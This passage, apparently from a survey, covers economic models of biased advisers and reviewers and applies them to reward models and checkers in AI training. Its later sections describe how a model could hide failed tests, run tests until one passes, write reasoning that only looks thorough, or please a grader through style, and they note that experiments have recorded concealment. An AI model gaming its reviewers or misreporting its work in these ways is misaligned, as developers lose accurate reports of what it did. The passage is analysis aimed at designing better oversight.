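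Completing the trial is worth 0.30 to this adviser, of which 0.04 comes from knowing more, 0.17 from persuasion, 0.07 from avoiding the inference the manager would draw from silence, and 0.02 from being free to hide a bad result. An adviser who shared the manager's 20% belief would get only the 0.04. The table shows the resulting effort and the manager's expected loss, calculated using the manager's own belief. With no adviser, the expected loss would be 0.160.

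| Adviser's belief | Arrangement | Chance of a completed trial | Results reported | Manager's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | manager decides | 7% | both | 0.157 |
| 80% | manager decides, result public | 35% | both | 0.145 |
| 80% | manager decides, result private | 50% | positive only | 0.143 |
| 80% | adviser decides | 7% | – | 0.505 |
| 5% | manager decides, result private | 4% | negative only | 0.159 |

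The manager does best with an adviser who disagrees and hides bad results. If that adviser did the same amount of work and reported everything, the loss would fall further, to 0.139, but requiring full reporting would also reduce the amount of work the adviser did. Xu and Suen (2012), in *Investment in Concealable Information*, found a starker version of this. A sender who only wants to sway the decision maker, and must reveal all the evidence, has no reason to collect any, because the decision maker's belief will on average end up where it started. Giving the sender more freedom to conceal evidence can therefore increase the amount revealed.

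Adding a second adviser doesn't reliably stop advisers from withholding evidence. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026), in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, found that when disclosure is costly, each adviser discloses less if there are others, and the decision maker can end up worse off even if the advisers have opposing interests.

### Why a little disagreement is better than none

Che and Kartik proved that a decision maker who can choose among advisers should always prefer one with at least a slightly different opinion to one who agrees. The adviser's motive to persuade grows with μ², where μ is the size of the disagreement. The loss from withheld evidence is of order μ³, because the range of signals the adviser hides has a width proportional to μ, and hiding a signal in that range causes a squared error at most proportional to μ². Halving a small disagreement therefore cuts the benefit to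 a quarter and the loss to an eighth, so the benefit exceeds the loss when the disagreement is small enough.

More disagreement isn't always better. If the decision maker tends to dismiss surprising evidence, an adviser with an extreme opinion expects to be ignored and makes less effort. The same happens when the decision maker isn't sure the adviser is competent and takes a surprising result as a sign of incompetence.

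The result also depends on the disagreement being about facts. Suppose the adviser has the same beliefs as the decision maker but would like every decision to be higher by *b*. This adviser doesn't expect evidence to move the decision in any particular direction, so it has no persuasion motive to search. It still searches more out of fear of an adverse inference, but for a small *b* the benefit of that extra search is no larger than the loss from withholding. In one of Che and Kartik's numerical examples, the preference bias had to reach about 1.4 before the decision maker preferred such an adviser to an unbiased one. If the adviser also has a different opinion, a preference bias in the same direction strengthens the motive to search, and one in the opposite direction weakens it. However, an opposite bias of exactly the right size cancels the disagreement that remains after a signal, so the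 adviser has no reason to hide anything.

Che and Kartik report a simple regression in which US Supreme Court majority opinions were longer when more judges dissented. This fits the persuasion motive, but hard cases could produce both long opinions and dissent.

### Handing the decision to the adviser

Che and Kartik found that advisers have less incentive to gather evidence when they make the decision themselves. Having control does encourage them to work harder, because nobody else can misuse their evidence. But it also lets them act on an untested opinion, so having no evidence is less of a problem, and this effect is larger. When findings are public, the net loss of incentive equals the persuasion term in the formula above. In the example, the adviser's chance of completing the trial falls from 50% to 7%, the same as for an adviser who agreed with the manager all along. The manager also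 has to accept an 80% investment that looks like a mistake.

In the public version, if the two differ only in preferences, delegation has no net effect on the incentive to search, but the decision maker still loses control of the decision.

### When the direction of disagreement matters

In Che and Kartik's main model, only the distance between the two opinions matters, because everyone is equally unsure. An adviser at −μ works as hard as one at μ, and it makes no difference whether the adviser or the reviewer is considered biased. In the trial example, however, an adviser who puts the technology's chances at 5% disagrees with the manager because the adviser is more certain that it will fail. This adviser sees little point in a trial and makes less effort than one who agrees with the manager.

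*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory on this difference. Suppose a president is 80% sure that policy R is right and appoints an expert to choose the policy. Choosing the right policy is worth 1, and the effort of learning which policy is right subtracts 0.3. An expert who is also 80% sure of R would be right 80% of the time anyway, so learning the truth adds only 0.2 and the expert doesn't bother. For an expert who is 60% sure, it adds 0.4, which justifies the effort. The president should therefore appoint the less certain expert.

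In Ilinov and colleagues' full model, the expert also chooses what kind of evidence to look for, and an expert with different beliefs looks for different evidence. The best expert leans the same way as the president but less strongly, so the direction of the expert's bias matters as well as its size. Ilinov and colleagues suspect that Che and Kartik's adviser, given the same choice, would try to persuade by gathering different evidence rather than more. This is a serious objection, because an adviser can usually choose which experiment to run.

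*When Is a Contrarian Adviser Optimal?* (Evans and Reiche, 2023) compares a contrarian adviser, whose bias goes against the decision the principal would make without advice, with a conformist, whose bias favours it. If only coarse information is available, the contrarian gathers more on average and is the better choice. The contrarian is also better if the adviser's evidence is verifiable, because it has less incentive to hide unfavourable findings. But if the adviser already knows everything, or can easily learn fine details, which adviser is better depends on the problem. For symmetric beliefs, the conformist is better when middling states are the most likely, and the contrarian is better when the likely states form two separate clusters. Here too the agent is the biased party, and the distance between its preferences and the principal's isn't enough to tell whether the bias helps.

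### A zealous searcher and a moderate reviewer

*Optimal Agency Bias and Regulatory Review* (Bubb and Warren, 2012) separates searching for pollutants from deciding how to regulate them. In the paper, a US president appoints the head of an agency that looks for pollutants worth regulating. The search takes effort, so the agency head is tempted to shirk. An agency head who cares more about clean air than the president does will search harder but also write stricter rules than the president wants.

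Suppose a rule of strictness *s* is worth *ks* − *s*²/2 to a person who puts weight *k* on the benefits. The agency finds a pollutant with probability *e*, and the effort this takes subtracts 2*e*² from its payoff. The president's weight is 1, and the most zealous candidate's is 2. Whoever sets the rule chooses a strictness equal to their own weight. These numbers are invented, but the equations come from the paper, with the scale simplified.

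| Agency's weight | Who sets the rule | Chance of finding a pollutant | President's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the agency | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | the agency | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 2 | the agency | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | a reviewer with weight 1 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 2 | a reviewer with weight 1.22 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

Without a reviewer, the president does best with a moderately biased agency. The zealot finds the most pollutants but regulates so strictly that the president gains nothing. Adding a reviewer who sets the strictness makes the zealot the best choice, so review encourages presidents to appoint more extreme people. The ideal reviewer is slightly biased in the agency's direction, because the zealot works harder when the final rule will be closer to what the zealot wants.

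In Bubb and Warren's model, the reviewer rewrites the rule in the same way however hard the agency searched, so disagreement between them only makes searching less rewarding. Disagreement can have the opposite effect in Turner's model, where approval depends on effort. In Bubb and Warren's model, the bias that helps is mainly the agency's, and it has to favour the task. For example, a president who mostly wants to find rules to relax should appoint someone less keen on regulation than the president is.

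Withholding also limits this arrangement. Suppose a pollutant's benefit from regulation is equally likely to be 1 or 3 per unit of strictness, and the agency learns which. If the pollutant is minor, with a benefit of 1, a reviewer with weight 1 would choose a strictness of 1 if told the truth and 2 if told nothing. An agency with a weight above 1.5 would prefer 2, so it hides that the pollutant is minor. An agency with a weight below 1.5 tells the truth, because a strictness of 2 would be too strict even for the agency. The president should appoint a less extreme agency that will disclose such details when they matter a lot, but accept the withholding in return for a harder search when they matter little.

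Bubb and Warren illustrate their theory with President Nixon, who appointed an energetic environmentalist, William Ruckelshaus, to run the new Environmental Protection Agency and then had the White House budget office review its rules. They didn't test the theory against other explanations, and presidents have many reasons for appointing zealots.

### Restricting or auditing a biased agent

A principal may have no reviewer and simply limit the agent's choices. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, showed that a small bias in the agent can help here too. Suppose the right decision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An unbiased agent who has learned nothing would choose 0.5. To give the agent more reason to do research, the principal can ban everything strictly between 0.46 and 0.54, but then an agent whose research fails has to choose one of those endpoints, which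 hurts the principal as well.

Now suppose the agent wants every decision to be 0.04 higher. The uninformed agent's favourite is 0.54, and the principal can ban everything between 0.50 and 0.58. The agent is indifferent between the endpoints, and Ball and Gao assume it picks the one the principal prefers, which is 0.50. The ban is as unpleasant for the agent as before, but a failed search now leads to the principal's own favourite decision.

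The benefit holds only for some effort costs and only for small biases. In the paper's main numerical example, the best bias is never more than about 0.045, although delegating to a fully informed agent would be worthwhile with a bias of up to 0.5. The agent is the biased party, and the direction of the bias doesn't matter because the set-up is symmetrical.

An agent who makes the same kind of decision many times also has a record that the principal can audit. *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies agents such as a visa officer who must make an effort to learn whether each applicant qualifies, and who gets a benefit *b* from one verdict, say approval, whether or not the applicant qualifies. The immigration authority is unbiased and pays the officer a fixed wage. It can audit cases, reduce the officer's workload or end the officer's employment.

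The authority audits approvals more often than refusals. As the officer passes audits, it audits less, and eventually it lets some cases go without investigation. Granting this lighter workload is worthwhile even when audits take little effort, because the prospect of it lets the authority audit less in every earlier period. If approval is the right verdict in a share *q* of cases, and investigating a case takes effort *c*, an officer with benefit *b* such that *qb* > *c* eventually loses the job despite having obeyed every rule. For example, if 40% of applicants are deserving, the benefit is 3 and the effort is 1, then *qb* is 1.2, which exceeds *c*. The authority no longer audits this officer's refusals, so it has to discourage false approvals partly by holding unaudited approvals against the officer, which makes a long enough run of deserving applicants look like bias.

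The authority may still gain from the officer's bias. A biased officer is keener to investigate, hoping to show that approval is justified, and values the lighter workload more because it leaves room to approve freely. Whether the authority gains depends on how large the bias is relative to the effort of investigating, and on how often the facts support approval. The model has no biased reviewer, so it does not cover the effects of differences between a reviewer and the officer.

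### An AI model that has to convince a sceptic

None of these papers is about AI, so applying them to AI models is extrapolation. For a model that must justify its answer to a sceptical reviewer, gathering evidence would mean doing a check whose result the model can't fix in advance and the reviewer can verify, such as running tests on code, looking up a source or solving the problem by a second method. A longer or more confident argument wouldn't count, because the model could write one for a wrong answer too. Withholding evidence would mean leaving out a failed test or a source that contradicted the answer. Inventing a test result would be forgery, which Che and Kartik's main model rules out, so the comparison holds only if the reviewer can rerun the test.

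In training, the model's actual accuracy takes the place of the adviser's belief, whether or not the model estimates that accuracy, because training averages rewards over actual responses. Suppose the model's answers are right 80% of the time, a test gives the correct verdict on 80% of answers, and the reward is the reviewer's confidence that the answer is right. The table shows the average reward for three reviewers.

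| Reviewer's starting confidence | No test | All results shown | Failed tests hidden | No test, silence counted as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (sceptical) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 80% (accurate) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 95% (credulous) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

With the sceptical reviewer, honest testing raises the reward because good answers do better than the reviewer expected, which is the persuasion motive. With an accurate reviewer, it makes no difference on average, as in Xu and Suen's model, and with a credulous one it lowers the reward. So the reviewer's bias can help here, but only if it is towards distrust.

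Hiding failed tests raises the reward with all three reviewers as long as they treat silence as if no test had taken place. A human decision maker who knows the adviser's incentives would become suspicious, but a fixed reward model won't treat silence as a bad sign unless it is trained or instructed to. If the developer tells the judge to treat a missing test as a failed one, hiding a failure no longer raises the reward, and skipping the test gives the rewards in the last column. Testing is then worth 0.30 with the accurate reviewer, the same as with the sceptic. A developer can therefore get the same incentive without the sceptic's distrust by giving this rule to an unbiased judge.

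Scepticism has a stronger effect when the reviewer can only pass or fail an answer. Suppose a reviewer passes any answer it thinks is at least 50% likely to be right. The sceptic then passes no untested answers, but if answers are tested, it passes the 68% that get a positive result. The accurate reviewer passes every answer, tested or not. Che and Kartik mention a similar result about juries, where a biased juror can only gain from new information if there are just two possible decisions and the default is unfavourable.

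Ilinov and colleagues' objection applies when the model can also choose its own tests. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) analyses a sender who privately chooses which experiments to run and which results to disclose. In the example, a wrong answer passes one test 20% of the time, but it passes at least one of five independent tests 67% of the time. A reviewer that accepts a single positive result would therefore reward the model for running tests until one passes. Experiments with trained models have also recorded concealment. Giving the reviewer a complete log of every test would prevent the model from hiding failed tests, but not from choosing tests that are easy to pass.

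Only one of Ahmadzadeh's instruments, the audit, carries over easily to AI training. A developer can check more often when the model gives its habitual answer, but a model in training gains nothing from a lighter workload, and the threat of dismissal doesn't change its parameters. Bubb and Warren's division of labour seems easier to copy. A developer could reward one model for finding as many possible bugs as it can and let a more neutral reviewer decide which to fix. The searching model would then have a reason to overstate minor bugs, just as the zealous agency hides that a pollutant is minor, so the reviewer would need its own way to measure each bug's severity.

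## Biased review of work that is only partly visible

A court reviewing a new pollution rule can check whether the agency answered objections and compiled a full record, but it is much worse at judging whether the agency's scientific analysis is sound. The White House office that reviews regulations is good at evaluating cost-benefit analyses but may be poor at judging harms that are hard to price. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson model this problem with a reviewer who sees only some of the agent's effort, whereas the reviewer in Turner's 2019 model saw all of it.

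### Too much visible effort and too little hidden effort

The agency divides its effort between visible work *a*<sub>O</sub> and hidden work *a*<sub>U</sub>. Both raise the rule's quality, *f*(*a*<sub>O</sub>, *a*<sub>U</sub>), with diminishing returns. The agency's cost, *c*, rises more and more steeply with total effort. The reviewer can only accept or reject the rule. It accepts if it infers that the rule is better than existing policy, which it values at *q*<sub>C</sub>.

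Hidden work can't affect the verdict, so the agency does it only for the sake of a better rule, and stops when

$$f_U(a_O, a_U) = c'(a_O + a_U)$$

The left side is the quality gained from a little more hidden work, and the right side is the burden of that work on the agency. Visible work increases this burden, because a busy agency finds any further task harder to take on. If the reviewer demands more visible work, the agency therefore does less hidden work. The reviewer knows this and allows for it when inferring the quality.

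In this invented example, quality is √*a*<sub>O</sub> + √*a*<sub>U</sub>, the cost is (*a*<sub>O</sub> + *a*<sub>U</sub>)²/8, and the agency values existing policy at 1.

| Reviewer's value for existing policy | Visible work | Hidden work | Quality of the rule | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or less | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2.1 | 1.48 | 0.78 | 2.10 | 1.46 |
| 2.2 | 2.10 | 0.56 | 2.20 | 1.31 |
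| 2.3 | 2.80 | 0.39 | 2.30 | 1.03 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0 | no rule | 1.00 |

A more hostile reviewer gets a better rule, but the agency wastes work producing it. The agency put in 3.19 units of work to reach a quality of 2.3, when 1.32 units of each kind, or 2.65 in total, would have been enough. In the last row, the waste prevents a rule altogether. The agency could have met the reviewer's standard with 1.44 units of each kind and kept a payoff of 1.36, but the reviewer could not have known that it had done the hidden half.

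The agency would therefore gain if its hidden work became visible. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson conclude that reformers should make overseers more expert and disclosure easier, since agencies already have a reason to disclose. Their conclusion assumes that the reviewer can't commit to a stricter standard than it really holds. A developer training an AI model can commit, and could use the extra visibility to demand more, so the conclusion doesn't carry over to training. The distortion also may not arise if visible and hidden work strongly reinforce each other, because demanding more visible work can then increase hidden work.

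### When a hostile reviewer helps the public

Whether the public gains from a more hostile reviewer depends on what is wrong with the agency. Suppose the problem is slack. The public, like the agency, values existing policy at 1, but it doesn't count the agency's effort as a loss, because the staff would otherwise have spent the time on leisure. The public's payoff is then the quality of the rule, which rises from 2.00 to 2.30 as the reviewer becomes more hostile. A reviewer who shared the public's view would approve the rule in the first row and change nothing. The public does best with a reviewer who values existing policy at about 2.31, far more than the public does. If the reviewer is any more hostile, the agency gives up and the public is left with existing policy, worth 1.

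If the problem is drift, the public shares the reviewer's high opinion of existing policy, and the agency's effort uses resources that the public wants for something else. When existing policy is worth 2.20, the public gets 1.31 from a reviewed rule (2.20 minus 0.89 for the effort), 1.50 from an unreviewed rule, and 2.20 from no rule. Review therefore helps only if it deters the agency from regulating, and a ban on regulating would have the same effect.

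The public's preferences may also lie between the agency's and the reviewer's. Even then, if the public doesn't count the agency's effort as a loss, it wants the most hostile reviewer the agency will tolerate.

None of this was written about AI, and the favourable case fits training only loosely. It assumes that effort is a burden only to the agent, but a developer pays for a model's computation and can make only a limited number of updates. A hostile grader that improves the model's work by wasting half the training run may not be worth using, even if the model never "gives up".

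### A supervisor who overweights one task

Work can suffer because the reviewer can't see it, as in Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson's model, or because the reviewer cares too little about it. *Biased Supervision* (Delfgaauw and Souverijn, 2016) gives the example of a shop manager who favors good service, while the chain that owns the shop values service and sales equally. The chain can't see how the salesman works, so it bases his bonus on the manager's report. This lets the manager tell him to focus on service and threaten him with a bad report if he doesn't.

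Write *e*₁ for effort on service and *e*₂ for effort on sales. The chain gets *e*₁ + *e*₂ minus the bonus, and the salesman's effort costs him half the sum of the squares. The manager puts weight η on service and 1 − η on sales, and observes the salesman's effort with probability *p*. When the chain sets the best bonus it can, the result is

$$e_1 = \frac{\eta\,p}{\eta^2 + (1-\eta)^2}, \qquad e_2 = \frac{(1-\eta)\,p}{\eta^2 + (1-\eta)^2}$$

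The formulas are exactly the same for a mechanical measure that gives service a weight of η and that, with probability *p*, the salesman can't falsify. A biased manager is therefore as bad for the chain as a badly chosen statistic. In both cases the chain offers a smaller bonus, because it is paying partly for the wrong work.

The chain can also require both a good report and a sales target. The table applies Delfgaauw and Souverijn's formulas to invented weights, with *p* = 0.8. The salesman can falsify the measure 20% of the time, or 90% in the last row.

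| What the bonus depends on (weight on service) | Effort on service | Effort on sales | Chain's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair manager (0.5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Biased manager (0.75) | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Very biased manager (0.9) | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.49 |
| Biased manager (0.75) and a measure that favours sales (0.25) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Biased manager (0.75) and a measure that also favours service (0.6) | 1.11 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
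| Biased manager (0.75) and an easily falsified measure that favours sales (0.25) | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.81 |

The moderately biased manager gets more service than a fair one would, but the lost sales outweigh what the chain gains from it. Adding a target based on a measure with the opposite bias removes the distortion completely, because the target keeps the manager from pushing the salesman into service, while the manager keeps the salesman from working only towards the target. If the measure also favours service, the chain can at best hold the manager to the measure's milder bias. If the salesman can usually falsify the figures, the manager can tell him to ignore the target, so the chain has to set one that suits the manager better. In every row where the chain combines the manager with a target, it still does better than with the manager alone.

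If the chain had two mechanical measures that both favoured service, it could cancel the bias by subtracting some of the worse one from the other. This doesn't work with a manager, because if a good report reduced the salesman's pay, the manager would threaten him with a good report.

Applying this to training is an extrapolation, but a fixed reward model resembles the statistic more than the manager. Suppose two qualities of a response are independent and equally easy to improve, and a reward model gives the first three times the weight of the second. An update of fixed size in the direction that raises the score fastest will then improve the first three times as much as the second, the same ratio as the salesman's effort. But there is no bargaining between a reward model and the policy, so a developer who has measured the model's bias, say towards long answers, can subtract it.

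A biased reviewer may be worth accepting if they have more expertise. Delfgaauw and Souverijn's formula implies that a chain with no other measure should prefer a specialist manager with a weight of 0.75 to an unbiased generalist if the specialist notices what the salesman is doing more than 1.25 times as often. They cite a study in which grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health judged proposals in their own field more accurately but also favoured them.

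### Reviewing procedure or judging substance

If partial visibility distorts effort, letting the reviewer see everything may not fix the problem. In Turner's 2022 model, an agent whose decision is visible to a biased reviewer may choose 0 instead of 1, or exaggerate, to avoid rejection. It may also stop working hard, which can leave even the reviewer worse off.

In an invented example, the right action is 0 in 50% of cases, 1 in 40% and 3 in 10%. The reviewer always wants an action one unit lower. High effort reduces the variance of the outcome from 1 to 0.4 but subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff.

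Under procedural review, the reviewer rejects careless work and accepts careful work. The agent works hard to keep its decision from being rejected, then chooses the action that suits the circumstances. The reviewer's expected loss is 1.4, of which 1 comes from its disagreement with the agent and 0.4 from imprecision.

Under substantive review, the reviewer rejects a 1 and accepts a 3 regardless of how careful the work is, so effort no longer changes any verdict. Effort gains the agent only 0.6, through better precision, and subtracts 1 from its payoff, so the agent stops trying and does 0 whenever 1 would be right. The reviewer likes those zeros, but the harm from careless work outweighs that benefit, and the reviewer's loss rises to 1.6. For anybody who just wants the right action, the loss rises from 0.4 to 1.4.

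More review can make the agent less accountable, even to the reviewer, but only under some conditions. When the agent would otherwise retreat to 0, the reviewer prefers to see only procedure if the gain in precision is large and effort is burdensome enough that the agent needs an incentive, but not so burdensome that the incentive fails. When the agent would exaggerate, the reviewer does better not seeing the decision whenever procedural review secures high effort. Patty and Turner find that review after the fact can distort an agent's choices so badly that the overseer has reason to forgo review entirely.

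### Severity without slant

A reviewer may be tough on everybody without disliking any particular kind of work. Stepanov's *Biased Performance Evaluation in a Model of Career Concerns* (2015) studies an employee who wants a promotion and an evaluator who recommends for or against it. The evaluator's severity determines the bar for a favorable recommendation, and extra effort matters only to an employee who might land near that bar. If ability follows a bell curve and the disutility of effort is quadratic, effort is greatest when the bar is at average ability and about 39% lower when the bar is one standard deviation away in either direction.

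The firm can't be trusted to keep to that standard, because once the work is done, it wants to keep anybody better than the alternative. A firm with no good replacement will keep almost everybody, so it should choose an evaluator who is harder on the employee than it would be. A firm that is hard to please should choose a lenient one. In both cases the firm accepts some wrong promotions or dismissals in return for effort, and it accepts more of them when the employee cares more about the promotion. But if the evaluator is too biased, the firm will ignore the recommendation and the employee will have no reason to impress anybody.

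Much of this is again about commitment, which developers need less help with. The shape of the effort curve is more relevant to training, where a pass-or-fail threshold can also be too easy or too hard for a model to learn from.

In Stepanov's model, the evaluator's toughness changes the standard. *Vague by Design* (Ostrizek, 2022) gives a reason for a firm to withhold bonuses even from some workers who meet the standard. Neither the firm nor the worker knows the worker's ability, and effort achieves more for able workers. Workers who get a bonus become more confident in their ability, and those who don't become less confident. On average, these changes raise the bonus needed to motivate effort. Suppose effort costs the worker 6 and raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points if ability is low and by 60 if it is high. A worker who thinks the two are equally likely expects effort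 to add 40 points, and so needs a bonus of 15 for success. If an evaluation changes the worker's estimated chance of having high ability to 20% or 80%, with equal probability, the bonus needed becomes 21.4 or 11.5, which averages 16.5.

Very discouraged workers are the most expensive, so the firm wants to avoid creating them. In the first of the model's two periods, the best evaluation is tough and imprecise, meaning that it never rewards bad work and sometimes fails to reward good work. Missing the bonus is then less discouraging, because good performers miss it too. In the second period, the firm evaluates precisely because it has no future motivation to protect. The firm also has reason to be tough when the worker is overconfident, because tough evaluation preserves the overconfidence. If the worker is underconfident, the firm either evaluates precisely to correct the mistake or, where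 learning would be too costly, rewards some bad work.

This argument gives little support for using tough graders for AI models. It depends on a worker drawing conclusions about their ability from a missed bonus and then demanding more to keep trying, but a model in training doesn't need a larger reward after a low one.

### An experiment on severe and lenient errors

*Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) tested both kinds of error on 84 people, mainly undergraduates, in a laboratory in Rome. Participants first spent ten minutes counting the ones in tables of 50 digits at €0.03 a table, which measured each person's speed. They then said, for each of three contracts, whether they would work for another 40 minutes towards a target of 90% of their earlier pace. The computer picked one of the three contracts at random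 and applied it.

Under the fair contract, everybody who met the target received €6.60. The severe contract denied this reward to 80% of those who met the target. The lenient contract paid it to everybody who met the target and to 80% of those who didn't. Working therefore raised a participant's expected pay by €1.32 under both the severe and lenient contracts. Some participants also received a fixed €5.28 whatever happened.

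| Fixed pay | Participants | Worked: fair | Worked: severe | Worked: lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 82.5% | 32.5% | 62.5% |
| €5.28 | 44 | 90.9% | 54.5% | 70.5% |

Both errors discouraged effort, but failing to reward good work reduced it about twice as much. In a regression across both groups, the severe contract reduced the share who worked by 43 percentage points and the lenient one by 20.

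Marchegiani and colleagues had predicted this from loss aversion. Working under the severe contract is a gamble that usually ends in disappointment, whereas under the lenient contract working guarantees the money and shirking is the gamble. They acknowledge that regret or a sense of unfairness could also explain the result. The experiment also measured effort mainly as a decision to take the job. Of the 45 people who accepted their contract, 44 met the target, so effort hardly varied once they had started.

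The two contracts correspond to a false negative rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 80%, respectively. In the formula from Gupta and Joshi's survey, the gap between the average rewards for right and wrong answers is 0.2 in both cases. The formula has no term for disappointment or unfairness, so if one error harms a trained model more than the other, the cause must be something else.

### Evaluators who misjudge the agent

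The reviewers discussed so far knew how effort turns into results. *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) studies an evaluator who has a fixed, mistaken belief about the agent's ability and learns about everything else from results. Suppose a school underrates a student. Her marks are better than the school expected, and since it won't revise its opinion of her talent, it concludes that studying is unusually productive for her. It then assesses her more closely, and she works harder because her marks now count for more. If the school overrates a student, his marks are worse than it expected, so it concludes that studying does little for him and assesses him less closely. He then works less, and his results seem to confirm the school's view.

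In the simplest version, results equal ability plus β times effort, plus noise, where β is the return to effort. The agent's effort is proportional to the intensity of assessment, and the evaluator assesses more when it believes β is high. The table uses invented costs, for which the correct return is 1 and the correct effort is 0.50.

| Evaluator's error about ability | Believed return to effort | Agent's actual effort | Effort the evaluator believes in |
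|---|---|---|---|
| underrates by 0.1 | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| none | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| overrates by 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

The two errors have asymmetric effects. When the evaluator underrates the agent, closer assessment makes results more sensitive to effort, so a smaller mistake about β explains the surprise, and beliefs stabilize. When it overrates the agent, looser assessment makes results less sensitive to effort, so a larger mistake is needed, and the mistake reinforces itself. With these numbers, overrating the agent by more than 0.125 pushes beliefs down to the lowest return that the evaluator considers possible. Even an error of 0.1 does so if the evaluator starts out pessimistic enough about effort.

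A low opinion of the agent therefore raises effort here, but it leaves the agent worse off. If employers reward only ability, the underrated student works more than the overrated one and earns less. Echenique and Li recommend making assessment easier, because more assessment reduces both underrating and overrating.

In AI development, the closest parallel to the biased evaluator is probably the developer rather than the grader. A developer who overestimates how capable a model was before training might blame a disappointing score on the training method and stop investing in it. This is an extrapolation, and a developer can test the model before training, whereas an evaluator with a fixed stereotype in effect refuses to check their assumption.

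### What AI reviewers see

When a model is in training, its hidden work is whatever part of a response the reviewer doesn't see. For example, an automatic checker in mathematics may check only the final answer. That hides nothing important if the developer only wants a right answer, but if the developer also wants a sound method, the method is hidden work, and a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof.

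A reviewer that reads the written reasoning sees more, but the model writes that reasoning and can learn to make it look thorough without thinking any better. In the rephrasing experiment from Gupta and Joshi's survey, much of the learning was about wording. A log of the tests a model ran, recorded by the developer's software, is better evidence of effort because the model doesn't write it.

Any reviewer that receives the full text can see its style, including length, layout and tone. Style is often the easiest thing for a policy to change, so a reviewer that can't verify the substance and judges by style encourages the distortion that Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson describe. A developer can borrow Turner's approach and show the reviewer less. If another program had first removed everything but the number, Egashira and colleagues' rigged checker would have had no formatting to penalize.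 This won't work on a reviewer biased against a method of proof, because the reviewer has to read the proof to judge it.

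## Reviewers that reject good work and reviewers that accept bad work

In Marchegiani and colleagues' study, participants' effort fell more when a contract withheld money they had earned than when it paid them money they had not earned. Models in training often show the opposite pattern. Many recover from a checker that rejects good answers, but a checker that accepts bad ones can leave them unable to do the task at all. The outcome depends on how much the training algorithm can learn from the verdicts and on whether the model can change how often the checker makes mistakes.

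### Groups that teach nothing

Group relative policy optimization learns nothing from a group of responses that all get the same verdict. Call such a group empty. If a pass-or-fail reviewer accepts a share *a* of all responses and the verdicts are independent, the chance that a group of eight is empty is

$$a^8 + (1-a)^8$$

Suppose a model gets 30% of its answers right. The table compares an accurate reviewer with two bad ones that make random errors. The last column is the average advantage of a right answer minus that of a wrong answer, counting empty groups as zero.

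| Reviewer | Responses accepted | Empty groups | Right answers among those accepted | Gap in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 30% | 6% | 100% | 1.96 |
| Rejects 90% of right answers | 3% | 78% | 100% | 0.25 |
| Accepts 90% of wrong answers | 93% | 56% | 32% | 0.24 |

Both bad reviewers have an index *J* (one minus the sum of the two error rates) of 0.1. The rejecting reviewer wastes many more groups, yet the average push towards right answers is almost the same. When it accepts just one response in eight, that response gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, so a rare acceptance has a large effect. In a typical group that isn't wasted, the accepting reviewer rejects only one response, which is certainly wrong, and training pushes that response down just as strongly.

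In this example *J* is a good guide to the average push, but it doesn't measure the waste. With the rejecting reviewer, nearly four in five groups of eight responses are empty and contribute nothing to training. Harder questions increase the waste. If only 2% of answers are right, an accurate reviewer leaves 85% of groups empty, and the rejecting reviewer leaves 98% empty.

### What the index predicts

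Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out why *J* matters so much when errors are random. In a large group, the gap in advantage between right and wrong answers is *J*/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If *p* is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, training changes it at the rate

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

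where η sets the size of each update. Apart from *J*, every factor after the minus sign is positive as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Wrong answers therefore die out if *J* is positive and take over if it is negative, and if it is zero the model only drifts. On this account, random errors change how fast a model learns but not where it ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". The equation also has a trap in it: a model that never gets a question right has *p* = 1, and *p* then stays at 1 whatever the reviewer does.

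Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs in groups of eight. They ran tests on each program and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. The table shows its score after two passes through the training problems, averaged over five runs.

| Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | *J* | Problems solved |
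|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The sign of *J* predicted every time whether the model improved or got worse, and a value only slightly below zero destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. But of the two reviewers with a *J* of 0.3, the one that rejected good programs produced the better model.

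Rad and colleagues link this difference to the long-run speeds in their theory, but those speeds favour the accepting reviewer. Late in training, errors should shrink in proportion to 1/*t*² if the reviewer never rejects right answers and only 1/*t* if it does. The start of training offers a better explanation. With 13% of answers right and groups of eight, the average gap in advantage is 0.75 for the rejecting reviewer and 0.60 for the accepting one. That calculation assumes the questions were equally hard, which they weren't, and a difference of 1.4 points in one experiment is small anyway.

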